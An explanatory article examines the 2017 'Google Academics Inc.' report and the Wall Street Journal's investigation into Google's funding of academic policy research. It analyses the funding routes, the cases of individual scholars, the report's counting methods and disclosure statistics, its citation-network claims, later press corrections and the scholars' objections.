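# "Google Academics Inc.": the 2017 report on Google-funded policy research

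## How Google paid for policy research, 2006 to 2016

On 11 July 2017 Campaign for Accountability (CfA), a non-profit watchdog in Washington, released the Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, a report on Google's funding of academic work about law and public policy. The Wall Street Journal published its own investigation the same day. The report lists 329 papers, with commentary, and CfA claimed that Google had "in some way funded" every one of them. That phrase caused a dispute because it covered professors who held Google grants, professors whose university centre had received Google money, and people who had taken a Google student stipend years earlier. Many of those listed protested within days. In a blog post, *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, Google called the report "highly misleading" and complained that CfA would not name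 its own corporate backers. The only one publicly known was Oracle, a rival of Google. Google had funded academic work on policy since at least 2006, and that funding is better documented than CfA's count of papers.

### Why a sponsor could go unmentioned

At most American law reviews, students choose and edit the articles, and the journals generally do not ask authors about conflicts of interest. Many leading medical journals do, and public funders such as the National Institutes of Health can attach conditions to their grants. Feldman, Lemley and colleagues (2016), in *Open Letter on Ethical Norms in Intellectual Property Scholarship*, point out that law has no funder with similar leverage, because few legal authors apply for federal money. Some universities had their own rules. Harvard's policy, which grew out of trouble at its medical school, also requires law professors to disclose relevant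 financial interests.

Legal scholars also post papers on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), which has no process for reviewing or rejecting them. Anyone with a password can upload a paper, and the academic search engine Google Scholar counts citations to it regardless of where it appeared. A congressional aide who found such a paper could not easily tell whether anyone had reviewed it or paid for it. A law professor who left a sponsor out of a footnote in 2012 had usually not broken any of the journal's rules.

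### The forms the money took

Google's main academic programmes paid mostly for computer science. Its Faculty Research Awards were worth up to $150,000 per researcher and supported 184 projects in 2015, and its Focused Research Awards had supported more than 100 projects since they began. The Google Transparency Project acknowledged that much of this work was technical. It criticised the share of funding that went to work on antitrust, privacy, copyright and patents. Google does not publish the size of that share.

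Many awards were unrestricted gifts, which placed no contractual conditions on what the recipient did or concluded. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher, had listed one of roughly $350,000 from Google on her CV before she became chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer-protection law. In January 2016 she gave a talk and the closing remarks at PrivacyCon, an FTC research conference. According to The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016), she did not mention the gift there, nor that Google had supported over half of the researchers who presented.

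Other scholars worked for Google as consultants or lawyers, sometimes through a firm, which makes the money hard to trace. Daniel Rubinfeld of Berkeley and James Ratliff of the consultancy Compass Lexecon acknowledged Google funding in three papers, in one case only through a correction after publication. Berkeley said it had received nothing from Google for Rubinfeld. The Google Transparency Project suggested, as one possibility, that the money had gone through Ratliff, but it had no document to confirm this.

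Students could get a Google Policy Fellowship, a stipend for working at a public-interest or policy organisation. Google lists its fellowships publicly and said in its reply that most other companies run similar schemes. These fellowships involved the smallest sums per person of all the funding routes.

Grants to research centres were much larger. In November 2006 Stanford Law School (2006) announced that Google had pledged $2 million to its Center for Internet and Society (CIS), founded by the law professor Lawrence Lessig in 2000. Lessig said the centre would use the money to build "a network of legal resources" for balancing copyright against free speech, and its newest venture, the Fair Use Project, planned to bring lawsuits. The following February the Wall Street Journal quoted an ethics expert who thought Stanford should have refused the gift because it fitted Google's interests too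 closely. Lessig denied any quid pro quo and promised that the centre would avoid litigation relating to Google. A month later its lawyers were representing plaintiffs who accused the media company Viacom of unjustly demanding that Google take a clip off YouTube. The Google Transparency Project treats this as a broken promise. The suit seems clearly related to Google, which owned YouTube, although Google was not the client.

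In 2012, however, researchers at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) helped to reveal that Google was circumventing the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid a $22.5 million fine. The Stanford Daily's *Law School refutes accusation that it segregates Google funding from privacy research* (2014) recounts this in its report on a newer accusation. Stanford had told a court that since 2013 Google's money was "specifically designated" for work other than privacy, and ProPublica's *Stanford Promises Not to Use Google Money for Privacy Research* presented this as a condition of the funding. Jennifer Granick, the centre's director of civil liberties, replied that she had drafted the sentence badly. She said the centre had other money for privacy research that year and had assigned Google's to different projects as a matter of budgeting. The centre says in its funding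 policy (*About Us*) that all donors agree to give unrestricted gifts.

Finally, Google's money reached policy researchers through class-action settlements. When a settlement is too small to divide among millions of people, a judge can give the money to non-profit organisations whose work indirectly benefits them, which is called a cy pres award. In 2011, a court approved such awards after a privacy suit over Buzz, Google's short-lived social network. Stanford's CIS, Harvard's Berkman Center and the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology were each awarded $500,000, and a Berkeley law clinic $200,000, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Court Issues Final Order and Approves Awards in Google Buzz Settlement*.

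Whether such awards count as Google funding depends on who picks the recipients. In a later $8.5 million settlement over search data, the plaintiffs' lawyers and Google chose six recipients, several of which Google already donated to, according to the case digest *PREVIEW of United States Supreme Court Cases*. An appeals court held that an earlier connection to Google does not by itself disqualify a recipient. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2019 over the plaintiffs' standing to sue, without deciding whether a settlement that pays only third parties is fair (Justia, *Frank v. Gaos*, 2019). In *No Surprise, CIS Reliably Sides With Users* (2012), Granick argued that centres like hers received the money because they worked for the users whose privacy the companies had violated. She also pointed out that EPIC, a privacy group left out of the first Buzz proposal, objected in court and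 won a share. Because Google strongly influenced where the money went but did not have the final say, and would have had to pay the sum to someone in any case, a cy pres award is much weaker evidence of sponsorship than a research grant.

### From wish list to draft

For *Paying Professors*, Mullins and Nicas (2017) made public-records requests covering more than a dozen professors and obtained thousands of pages of emails. They reported payments of $5,000 to $400,000 for individual work. Public-records laws generally apply only to state universities, so the emails contain little about private ones such as Harvard and Stanford.

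In some years, Google officials in Washington began by drawing up wish lists of papers, with a working title, abstract and budget for each, and then looked for willing authors, according to a former employee and a former lobbyist. Both sources are anonymous in the full story, which Fox Business carried from the Dow Jones wire as *Paying Professors*, and no list is reproduced there. In a March 2013 email that resembles such a list, Paul Shaw, a Google policy official, sent the Florida law professor Daniel Sokol the names of a dozen law professors with specific topics for their papers.

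In 2010 Google put Deven Desai, then a researcher in law and technology at Princeton, in charge of finding authors. Desai told the Journal that over the next two years he spent more than $2 million on conferences and papers, paying each author $20,000 to $150,000. His job included compiling a list of the major academics in intellectual property so that Google's lobbyists knew whom to follow and perhaps approach. Desai, who left in 2012 and later became a professor at Georgia Tech, described the payments as gifts and said, "Recipients can do what they want." His figures suggest about a million dollars a year, and the former employee and the former lobbyist put total spending in the low millions. The Google Transparency Project wrote of "millions of dollars each year" for helpful papers, which is more than these accounts support. Among Google's opponents, Microsoft had paid Ben Edelman of Harvard,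 who wrote papers accusing Google of abusing its dominance, and AT&T and Verizon had funded work against the company.

Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, approached Google with an idea about copyright that he thought the company would find useful. He received $18,830 and published the paper in 2012 without naming Google as his sponsor. "That's purely oversight," he told the Journal. He said that the money had not influenced him and that Google had set no conditions. He could even have used it to open a doughnut shop, he said, and would have lost only future grants. In some of its funding letters, Google said only that it would "appreciate" an acknowledgement, although it stated in 2017 that it would "expect and require" one.

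Ryan Calo's case involved far more money, but the link between the money and his papers was less direct. Google made several gifts of $400,000 in 2010 for research on protecting users' privacy, and one of them supported Calo, then a research fellow at Stanford. He later published two papers on the subject and disclosed the funding in only one. In the other, he suggested finding better ways to notify people about data collection before giving up on notice as a form of regulation. That position suited Google, whose critics wanted limits on the use of data. Calo responded that Google had paid Stanford, not him, but that he should have disclosed the support in both papers. He kept sending drafts to Google officials after he moved to the University of Washington, and in January 2014 a Google spokeswoman tried unsuccessfully to get him on National Public Radio to talk about government surveillance.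 He told the Journal that scholars who want to have an impact need to hear from the companies they write about.

Google's unrestricted grants could still come with expectations, most clearly in the case of Michael Carrier of Rutgers Law School. In July 2011 Google awarded him $40,000 for research on copyright, secondary liability (the liability of a service for what its users do) and innovation. Derek Slater, the Google policy manager who oversaw the programme, called the grant unrestricted, but Google expected Carrier to report on his progress and planned annual reviews. Congress was then considering bills that would have made internet companies liable for pirated material, and Slater was organising the campaign against them. In his 2012 paper, *Copyright and Innovation: The Untold Story*, Carrier acknowledged Google's support and said that Slater and Google's copyright counsel had helped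 him formulate his interview questions. The Google Transparency Project objected that at least eight of his other papers in line with Google's positions had no such acknowledgement, but it did not show that Google had paid for any of them.

Sokol earned his money by organising symposia. He invoiced Google for $5,000 after the patent symposium for which Shaw had supplied the names; the professors who wrote for it received nothing. That September Rob Mahini, a Google lawyer, chose the participants for a second online symposium. When recruiting went badly, Sokol asked whether Google could offer them "some 'encouragement'". He declined to tell the Journal what he had meant, and Google said it had paid no professor to take part. Sokol billed Google another $5,000 after the symposium.

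Sokol was also a part-time attorney at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, Google's outside law firm. In early 2016 he and a partner there published a paper in which they saw no cause for antitrust concern in how online firms use large stores of personal data. They joked in a footnote that if anyone had sponsored the work, they would be "sipping Mai Tais" on a beach in Hawaii. Nobody has shown that the footnote was false, since the $5,000 invoices were for the symposia. Sokol named the firm but did not tell readers that Google was a client. Vanian (2017) had to correct *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers* on whether he had named the firm. By July 2016 Sokol was naming Google in a disclosure on another paper. He told the Journal that he should have disclosed the sponsorship of the symposia and had since done so, and that he discloses any support for his articles.

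Jorge Contreras of the University of Utah disclosed Google's support in both papers it helped to fund, but did not mention the relationship in his other work on patents. In 2015 Google paid for a symposium he organised in Washington on companies that pledge not to enforce some of their patents. Around the same time he sent Google's lawyers and policy staff his own paper on the subject and asked for comments. One lawyer replied that it was "in really great shape!" and arranged a phone call to discuss a few related points. Contreras said he had sent the paper as a courtesy to the sponsor, and that academics commonly ask for comments from the companies they write about.

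Daniel Crane, an antitrust specialist at the University of Michigan, turned down a research grant from Google. In July 2011, as the FTC was preparing a major investigation of the company, a Google legal assistant asked whether he still wanted the grant for a paper on search neutrality, the principle that a search engine should not favour its owner's other products. She asked again a month later. Crane eventually replied that he would do his "own thing for the time being" and that they might revisit the matter once he had a draft. In November he sent Google the draft and asked for reactions. It argued against search neutrality, as Google would have wished, and the company invited him to present the paper at conferences. He told the Journal that such funding "does get in the way of objective academic research". He later objected to the publication of the emails.

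Google got the paper it wanted from Crane without paying for it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was buying opinions. None of the emails the Journal quoted shows a scholar changing a conclusion at the company's request. Contreras, who had taken Google's money, thought nobody was being dishonest, but he said that Google picks "the right people", scholars whose conclusions it can predict and will like. Calo similarly said that Google looks for work that fits a position it already holds and amplifies that work. If they are right, the money affected which arguments reached Washington, and how prominently, even where it didn't change any scholar's view.

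### How Google used the papers

In 2011, after a Senate hearing on Google's power, the company's former chief executive Eric Schmidt answered written questions from the head of the antitrust panel. To argue that Google faced serious competition, he quoted a study by David Balto, whom he accurately described as a former policy director of the FTC. He did not say that Google had paid for the study. His description encouraged senators to read a commissioned paper as the judgement of a former regulator.

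Balto's disclosures were inconsistent. In 2012 the technology site GigaOm ran an article in which he criticised Apple and Microsoft over patents. His representative had told the editors, when asked, that Balto had never had a commercial relationship with Google. After learning that Google had paid him for white papers, the editors added a note saying that they would otherwise "never have published this piece". A year later a Google lobbyist emailed a Balto op-ed to a White House technology official without mentioning the connection. Balto had disclosed it at the end of the article, where the official would have found it by clicking through.

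Google's lawyers also sent the papers to the agency investigating the company. In September 2012, as the FTC neared a decision on whether to bring antitrust charges, Susan Creighton of Wilson Sonsini sent its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, an eight-page defence of Google and attached research that the company had funded. She cited a study by Einer Elhauge of Harvard Law School and, according to the Google Transparency Project, did not disclose Google's payments to him. Her materials also included work by Michael Salinger of Boston University, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Economics and a paid adviser to Google during the investigation. Leibowitz had less reason to discount a Harvard professor's study as advocacy than a letter from Google's lawyers. The FTC closed the investigation in early 2013, and the published record does not show whether the attached papers influenced the outcome.

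### The 2016 call to action

Some legal scholars had become uneasy by 2016, when Robin Feldman, Mark Lemley, Jonathan Masur and Arti Rai published their open letter on ethical norms, with about fifty signatories, including Contreras. They wrote about corporate money in intellectual property law generally and did not single out Google. They relied on evidence from medicine, including a 2003 review in which industry-sponsored trials were 3.6 times more likely than others to reach conclusions favourable to industry. They also wrote that it would be improper to criticise scholars for breaking norms that did not yet exist. That is a fair defence of much that law professors had left out of their footnotes before 2016.

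The signatories agreed to disclose their own income in two places. They must disclose funding that contributed to a particular piece of research, including money for assistants or data, in the work itself. They must list consulting, legal clients and other relevant funding of $1,000 or more on their faculty website or somewhere equivalent. They also agreed to publish the donors of any centre they run and to refuse research in which a sponsor dictates the conclusions or can veto publication.

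Lemley, a professor at Stanford, had represented Google as outside counsel, and his wife had worked there. The Google Transparency Project charged that he "has not followed his own proposed standards since", and named four works in which he had not noted his financial connections to the company. One of them, *The Patent Crisis and How the Courts Can Solve It*, is a book from 2009. The letter required a note on a paper only if Google had paid for the research, and the project offered no evidence of such payment for the other three works. The letter did require Lemley to list Google publicly as a client. His CV on Stanford's website lists Google under two law firms, but that version has entries from 2025, so it doesn't establish what the site displayed in 2017.

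Lemley is not known to have replied publicly to the charge. Three days after making it, the Tech Transparency Project called one of his older disclosures "something of a model" in its *Google Academics Inc. Update*. In that disclosure, part of a 2009 paper on the Google Books settlement, Lemley wrote that Google was paying him in the case, that his wife worked for the company, and that he was "not an unbiased observer".

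## The report and the Wall Street Journal story of 11 July 2017

### Who made the report

CfA launched the Google Transparency Project in April 2016 and refused from the start to say who was paying for it. Roberts (2016), in *Who's Behind This Shadow Group Attacking Google?*, suspected astroturfing, a corporate campaign posing as a grass-roots one. Microsoft told him it was not a donor, and Oracle did not respond.

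That July CfA published a report on Google-funded speakers at privacy conferences, and the 2017 report builds on it. Daniel Stevens, then CfA's deputy director, suggested to a reporter that donors would not give without anonymity, and he declined to say whether any of them competed with Google. The reporter's outlet, the San Jose Mercury News technology blog SiliconBeat, then gave CfA $1 and received a tax receipt from a large charity called the New Venture Fund. This led to SiliconBeat's *Google’s Secretive and Deep-Pocketed Foe Heavily Funded by Gates, Hewlett Foundations* (2016), whose headline was wrong. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Correction* (2016), a consulting firm had sent the receipt in error. CfA belonged to a different non-profit, the Hopewell Fund, and officials of both organisations said neither the Gates nor the Hewlett foundation had given to Hopewell.

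In August 2016, Oracle's senior vice president Ken Glueck said the company was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)", according to *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (Roberts, 2016). Oracle was fighting Google in court over intellectual property at the time. Stevens declined to name the other contributors. When the report on academics appeared a year later, an Oracle spokesperson told Vanian that the company had "absolutely nothing to do with this report".

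Both of Oracle's statements can be true, since a company can support a project without commissioning a particular report. Nobody has established how much Oracle gave, or whether it was still giving in 2017. A technology blogger could not find out when the money arrived, but traced most of CfA's later income in tax filings. According to Pixel Envy's *My ‘Not a Shadowy Nonprofit Group’ T-Shirt Has People Asking Questions Already*, two foundations and a trade union gave all but $28,456 of CfA's $1.2 million in donations in 2019. Direct corporate donations must therefore have been very small that year, but this does not show how large they were in 2017. The project took the name Tech Transparency Project in 2020. It now lists several foundations as funders and says it accepts no money from corporations.

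CfA wanted scholars to name their funders so that readers could judge the work in context, but it would not name its own. When Press Gazette, a British trade publication with its own campaign against Google's and Facebook's share of advertising, asked who funded the project, Stevens replied, "We think our work speaks for itself" (Ponsford, *Transparency Project declines to reveal who funded its research into Google grants*). Oracle's interest is a good reason to check the report's figures, but it does not make them wrong, and CfA published enough detail for others to test many of them.

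### How the project built its list

The Google Transparency Project started with conference programmes and the CVs of authors with known ties to Google. It then ran three kinds of search on Google Scholar:

- **Award recipients.** The project took names from Google's public pages on research awards and policy fellowships. It searched for each name together with policy keywords such as "antitrust", "net neutrality", "copyright infringement" and "taxes", and kept papers that appeared after the year of the author's first award.
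- **Thanks to Google.** It searched for the same keywords together with phrases such as "grateful to Google" and "Google research grant".
- **Other papers by known authors.** It took the authors from the search for thanks and from its preliminary research, and looked for more of their work on the same policy subjects.

An analyst checked the results of each search by hand, removed papers unrelated to Google's policy interests and recorded whether the rest acknowledged Google's support. The analyst did not have to establish that Google had paid for a paper. There was also no time limit, so a paper published ten years after a single award could still count. The project listed 150 papers because of indirect links, but its methodology includes no rule for deciding which universities, centres and think tanks were Google-funded.

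The disclosure rate depends strongly on the mix of searches. A search for papers that thank Google can find only papers that disclose, so every paper without an acknowledgement must have come from the other searches or the preliminary research. There the project was looking for people with a link to Google, whether or not the company had paid for the work. The project did not say how many papers each search produced.

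If a professor received one Google grant, acknowledged it in the paper it funded, and later wrote four papers on the same subject without Google's money, the report would list all five papers and count four of them (80%) as having undisclosed Google funding.

For example, the report lists ten papers by Geoffrey Manne, who founded a think tank called the International Center for Law & Economics. Six of them have no disclosure. The report offers no evidence that Google paid for those six, and Google named the think tank on its public list of organisations it supports. Still, Manne was defending Google in an antitrust dispute while Google was funding his organisation, and a reader of any of the ten papers would have wanted to know that.

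The searches could also miss scholars who concealed Google funding, if their grants were not on Google's public pages and they never thanked the company anywhere. The project acknowledged that its list was "by no means comprehensive". The list shows that many papers had some link to Google, but it cannot be used to estimate how often Google-funded scholars disclose their funding.

### The disclosure figures

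The PDF of the report has a table of the 329 papers by type of funding and acknowledgement. The table gives 29 papers with indirect funding and an acknowledgement, but this is a misprint, because the totals work only if the number is 19. The figures below include that correction and added percentages.

| | Direct funding | Indirect funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding acknowledged | 94 | 19 | 113 |
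| Funding not acknowledged | 85 | 131 | 216 |
| Total | 179 | 150 | 329 |
| Share not acknowledged | 47% | 87% | 66% |

The project emphasised the 66% figure, which combines authors who had received money from Google with authors who only worked at or were affiliated with an organisation that had. Many in the second group had no grant of their own to acknowledge, and they account for 131 of the 216 papers without an acknowledgement.

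The project wrote that authors failed to disclose direct funding "in more than a quarter (26%) of cases". That figure is 85 out of all 329 papers, though most readers would take it as a share of the directly funded papers, which is 85 out of 179, or 47%. The mistake made Google's grantees look better than the project's data did, so it was probably carelessness and not an attempt to exaggerate. The project counted a paper as directly funded if an author had received Google money at some point, even if Google had not paid for the paper, so the 47% is not a rate of concealment either.

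The Google Transparency Project's web version has slightly different figures. It lists 330 papers, 65% of which did not disclose the funding. Adding one paper that acknowledged the funding would produce both changes. The web version's description of the citation network still refers to 329 papers.

On the day of publication, CfA described the list in stronger terms. In a reply to Google, Campaign for Accountability (2017) quoted Stevens as saying that the project had documented more than 325 papers "paid for by the company" to further its policy aims. The project's own table contradicts the claim that Google paid for them all, since 150 had only an indirect link. The claim about their purpose is also doubtful, because the project included papers whether or not they supported Google. It wrote that the "overwhelming majority" did, but gave no count.

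In the same statement Stevens put Google "in the same league as Big Oil and Big Tobacco". The report bases the tobacco comparison mainly on George Mason University in Virginia. Robert Tollison, an economist there, had recruited academics to write op-eds for the tobacco industry, and Henry Manne, Geoffrey's father and a former dean of the law school, had used the industry's money to hold seminars for judges. Google later gave the university $762,000 while Joshua Wright, who wrote papers supporting the company and then became an FTC commissioner, was teaching there. A shared university and a family tie are weak evidence that Google was following the tobacco industry's example. The wish lists and the search for willing authors that the Journal reported are much closer to what Tollison did.

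### Papers and regulatory threats

Campaign for Accountability's press release, *New Report Reveals Google's Extensive Financial Support for Academia* (2017), stressed that the number of Google-funded studies "spiked" when regulators threatened the company's business. Antitrust was the largest subject, with 113 papers, at least 50 of them from 2011 to 2013. The overall number of studies peaked in 2012, while the FTC and the European Commission were investigating Google. Papers on competition declined after the FTC closed its case in early 2013 and increased again in 2015, when the Commission filed formal charges. Copyright papers rose sharply in 2012, during the fight over the anti-piracy bills in Congress, and peaked in 2013.

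Scholars who have never received money from Google also write about search engines during major investigations. To show that funding caused the peak, the project would have had to find that Google-funded papers increased faster than unfunded papers on the same subjects, but it did not compare the two.

The figures also count papers by when they were published, not when Google paid. Google made its pledge to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in 2006, but under the project's rules a 2012 paper by someone at the centre would have added to that year's peak. The Journal found better evidence of when Google paid in Deven Desai's account of funding papers and conferences from 2010 to 2012, when the threats from Congress and the FTC were growing. His account makes it plausible that Google paid for more policy research because it was under pressure, but the publication dates add little to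 the case.

### The citation network

The researchers also inferred that Google had created an "echo chamber" of papers that cited each other. They used Google Scholar's list of citing articles for each of the 329 papers and found nearly 6,000 citations in more than 4,700 articles. Of the 329 papers, 119 (36%) cited at least one other, and 783 articles from outside that group cited two or more of them.

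According to the report, the "principal reason" these papers were cited so often was that other Google-funded authors cited them. The project's own numbers rule this out. More than 4,600 of the citing articles came from outside the list, and 783 of those contained at least two of the citations, so together they account for at least about 5,400. That leaves at most about 600, or roughly a tenth of the total, for the Google-funded papers. The project suggested that the funded authors' citations encouraged others to cite the same work, but it did not examine who cited a paper first.

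The project did not say how often papers in one field normally cite each other, so it is unclear whether 36% is high. People who write about search neutrality naturally cite other work on it. Some authors also had several papers on the list, and the project did not say that it had excluded self-citations. It pointed out that the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti cited 13 other Google-funded papers in *The Economics of Privacy*, but that article is a survey of the field, so it cites a great many papers of every kind. A useful comparison would count the citations among a similar number of unfunded papers on the same subjects.

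The interactive graph makes the network look denser than it was. The Tech Transparency Project's *The Google Galaxy* explains that the full network was too big to display, so the graph leaves out unfunded articles that cite only one paper on the list. That removes more than 3,800 articles, over four-fifths of the unfunded ones.

The project also wrote that Google-sponsored studies "largely fail to meet commonly-accepted academic standards", mainly because many had not gone through peer review, but it did not count how many. Peer review is not standard at law journals, so the same objection applies to law professors without Google funding.

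### The Journal's count

The Wall Street Journal analysed CfA's data for its own story and found a much smaller number. According to the version of the story that Fox Business carried, Google had funded roughly 100 papers on public policy since 2009, and most of them mentioned its support. About 100 more were by authors with financing from think tanks or university centres that Google and other technology companies funded, and most of those papers did not disclose the companies' support.

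CfA and the Journal gave readers very different impressions from the same data. The Journal did not publish its criteria, and its later starting date probably explains only part of the gap. It seems to have counted papers that Google had helped to pay for, while CfA counted papers by anyone Google had ever paid. This would fit the table, where 94 directly funded papers carry an acknowledgement, close to the Journal's 100. If so, the Journal's method may partly explain its high disclosure rate, because an acknowledgement is often the only public sign that a company has paid for a paper.

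The Journal was less careful at the top of its story, where it wrote that Google had helped finance "hundreds of research papers" over the previous decade to defend itself against regulators. Its own analysis supports "hundreds" only if papers with funding through institutions are included, and the Journal did not show that Google had paid for the research in those papers or intended it as a defense against regulators.

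The Journal disclosed more than CfA about who had an interest in the story. It told readers that CfA had campaigned against Google and received funds from Google's rivals, including Oracle. It also disclosed that its owner, News Corp, had complained formally to European regulators about how Google handled news articles in search results, and was among the publishers that wanted payment for content Google linked to. These interests matter more for the count of papers than for the emails, which the Journal obtained itself. Google attacked CfA's list in its blog post but, as Vanian noticed, did not mention the emails.

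### Changes and corrections in the press

The Journal changed its description of the payments after publication. In the version of 11:01 a.m. on 11 July, Google had been "paying stipends of $5,000 to $400,000", wording that CfA also preserved in an extract on its website. By 9:54 that evening the story's heading no longer included the word "stipends", and in the newswire text three days later Google was "paying $5,000 to $400,000 for the work". A stipend normally goes to a person, and Ryan Calo said that his $400,000 had gone to Stanford. The new wording no longer implied that the money went to individuals, but it still suggested that Google was buying particular papers, which does not fit the unrestricted gifts at the top of the range.

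Other outlets then applied the Journal's range of payments to CfA's longer list. The Guardian article *Google spends millions on academic research to influence opinion, says watchdog* (Solon, 2017) said the 329 papers were written by people "who were paid between $5,000 and $400,000", but many of them had received nothing from Google personally. The article also repeated the 26% as the share of directly funded papers without a disclosure, which was the natural reading of CfA's sentence but was wrong. CfA itself reposted a commentary, *Looks Like Google Bought Favorable Research To Lobby With*, that gave the range as the price of hundreds of papers "a pop".

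The Journal issued a formal correction on a different point. According to Dow Jones Newswires' *Correction to an article on Google's academic influence* (2017), the story had presented a paraphrase of some of Desai's words as a direct quotation. In the corrected sentence, the statement that Google's lobbyists could "potentially target" academics for papers is the Journal's paraphrase. The correction does not mention the number of papers or the change from "stipends".

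On 13 July, Fortune corrected what Vanian's article had said about Daniel Sokol's law firm. But the article still wrongly says that Google told the Journal it "did not pay any professors". Google had denied only that it paid professors to take part in a symposium Sokol was organising.

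## Objections and corrections, July 2017

On 14 July, three days after the report appeared, the Tech Transparency Project, as it is now called, published an update replying to the academics who had complained. It named fourteen scholars, most of whom objected to the rules that linked their papers to Google. The project defended nearly all of those rules. A few scholars had found factual errors, which it corrected.

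### The rules for counting a paper

| Link to Google | Who objected | The project's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a centre that Google funds | Annemarie Bridy | The centre does not pay her | Two papers removed |
| Affiliation with a centre that Google funds | Barbara van Schewick | Money is fungible | Papers kept |
| A co-author with Google funding | Aaron Perzanowski, Daniel Solove, Sascha Meinrath | The entries name only the funded author | Papers kept |
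| Google money for earlier work | Solove, about his co-author's award | Past funding can influence later papers | Papers kept |
| A past Google Policy Fellowship | Casey Fiesler, Sarah T. Roberts, Victor Pickard | Google uses fellowships to influence future scholars | Papers kept |
| A cy pres award to an author's employer | Perzanowski | The awards help groups that support Google's policies | Papers kept |

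Bridy, a law professor at the University of Idaho, was an affiliate scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The project had listed two of her 2016 papers on copyright. It removed both after she explained that the position was unpaid, saying that an affiliation might be valuable to a scholar but "this database is about funding". By that reasoning it should have removed the papers of every unpaid affiliate who had no other link to Google, but it did not say that it had looked for any. The same problem had come up in 2016, after CfA's report on speakers at privacy conferences, when The Intercept pointed out that Omer Tene, another affiliate of the Stanford centre, did not seem ever to have received money from Google.

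Van Schewick's connection was closer, because she directs the centre. Stanford objected that the law school pays her salary, research support and travel from its general budget, and that none of the centre's resources go to her work. Stanford CIS still says this on its website, and adds that she has received no corporate funding, direct or indirect. The project thought Stanford was drawing "too fine a distinction", since a dollar that Google gives to one part of a university frees a dollar for another. It also noted that she had written at least seven studies in favour of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, which Google had long supported.

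The point about fungible money is plausible if the law school would otherwise have paid for the centre itself, but the argument has no obvious limit. Google pays for computer science at many universities, and if money moves freely within each of them, their law professors are Google-funded too. The project's better reason for counting institutions was that a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by paying an author's employer. The project also had emails showing that Google's policy staff regularly asked academics at places like George Mason University for help, whether or not those academics had received money personally. Those emails are a good reason to examine the people in them, but they are little evidence about everyone else at a funded institution.

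The project's decision to include papers with only one funded author is easier to defend. Perzanowski, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who had written with Jason Schultz, tweeted that he had "never received a penny from Google". The project agreed and replied that its entries named Schultz as the funded author. If it had left out every paper with an unfunded co-author, it would have lost most of its list. Solove, of George Washington University, got the same answer about three papers he had written with Paul Schwartz, who received a Google research award in 2011. Readers should know if a company has paid any of an article's authors. Still, each entry gave the full citation, so Perzanowski's name appeared in a database of "Google-funded academic papers", and readers had to check the funding details to see that Google had funded Schultz and not him.

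Meinrath, of the University of Pennsylvania, was in the database only because he had co-written work with Marvin Ammori, a paid consultant to Google. He protested that Google had never funded his research, but acknowledged that he had "obtained money from the company for other projects". The Google Transparency Project had not known about that money and said it would otherwise have listed him as a funded author.

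Solove also objected to how long an award counted. He denied that everything Schwartz had written since 2011 was "somehow sponsored by Google". The project replied that if Google had paid an author for five papers on a subject, its money could clearly influence a sixth, because the sixth would draw on the other five and the author might hope for more funding. This argument is persuasive for someone with a long series of grants, but the rule applied equally to someone with only one, for whom the argument is much weaker.

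Maurizio Borghi of Bournemouth University is an example of the second kind. He received a Google award in 2014 and later wrote a paper on crowdsourcing copyright clearance. On 12 July he exchanged emails about his entry in the database with Tom Whipple, who was checking it for The Times (Whipple and Borghi 2017). Borghi said that the European Commission and national agencies had funded the research, as the paper's first footnote stated, and that Google's award was paying part of a PhD studentship on the digitisation of cultural heritage. He also said the award had not stopped him from criticising Google, but the book he cited dates from 2013, before he received it. Calling the paper Google-funded was misleading, although its subject is close enough to the studentship's that a reader might want to know about the award.

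The 2016 open letter on ethical norms sensibly calls for awards like Borghi's to be disclosed on the professor's website rather than in the paper. The project looked for acknowledgements only in the papers, so it could count a professor who followed the letter exactly as having failed to disclose.

The project was least sure of its rule on fellowships, which it had debated before publication. Fiesler and Roberts had published the listed papers several years after their fellowships. Pickard, a fellow in 2008, denied that his stipend meant Google had influenced a paper he published three years later. The project granted that Fiesler and Roberts had "valid points" but changed nothing, arguing that Google chose promising students "precisely to influence their thinking". It also cited law professor Frank Pasquale's view that even small sums can have a major impact.

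That may well be why Google pays for fellowships, but the project had no evidence that they work. A student who applies to spend a summer at a digital-rights group probably already agrees with Google on some copyright questions. To find out whether the stipend made a difference, the project would have had to compare fellows with unsuccessful applicants.

Perzanowski's last objection concerned cy pres awards. His co-author Schultz had worked at a Berkeley law clinic and at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which together received $1.2 million in court-approved awards from a class-action settlement with Google. The project counted these awards because critics had described such awards as a way for Google to direct money to its supporters. Granick had answered that charge in 2012. She called the supposed alliance between technology companies and civil-liberties groups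 against copyright enforcement a myth, partly because Google had become a media company with its own deals for original content on YouTube.

The money could also fund work that Google had little reason to want. According to the blog post *Stanford, Google, Privacy, Money, Ethics*, Stanford's centre applied for funds from a privacy case against Google to study mobile privacy, privacy-enhancing technologies and state privacy laws. Such an award is closer to a penalty that funds scrutiny of the company than to sponsorship.

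Perzanowski also pointed out that he and Schultz had written one of their papers in 2011, while the database dated the award to 2012. The project replied that the court had approved the award in May 2011 and that some versions of the paper were dated 2012. It added that Google had given Schultz's employer at least $25,000 in 2010, though it called him "Schwartz", apparently confusing him with Solove's co-author. It also said that Schultz had once practised at a law firm whose clients included Google. By counting links like these, the project could probably have connected a large share of American internet law specialists to Google.

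### Errors that the project admitted

Dan Pemstein of North Dakota State University had disclosed Google's funding in full in a paper on internet censorship in democracies, but the project recorded in its database that he had not. He told the project that he insisted on disclosure because he was concerned about links between Google and academics. The project had also missed an acknowledgement in a paper by Nicolo Zingales on the liability of internet companies in Africa. It apologised to Pemstein, promised to correct his entry and updated Zingales's.

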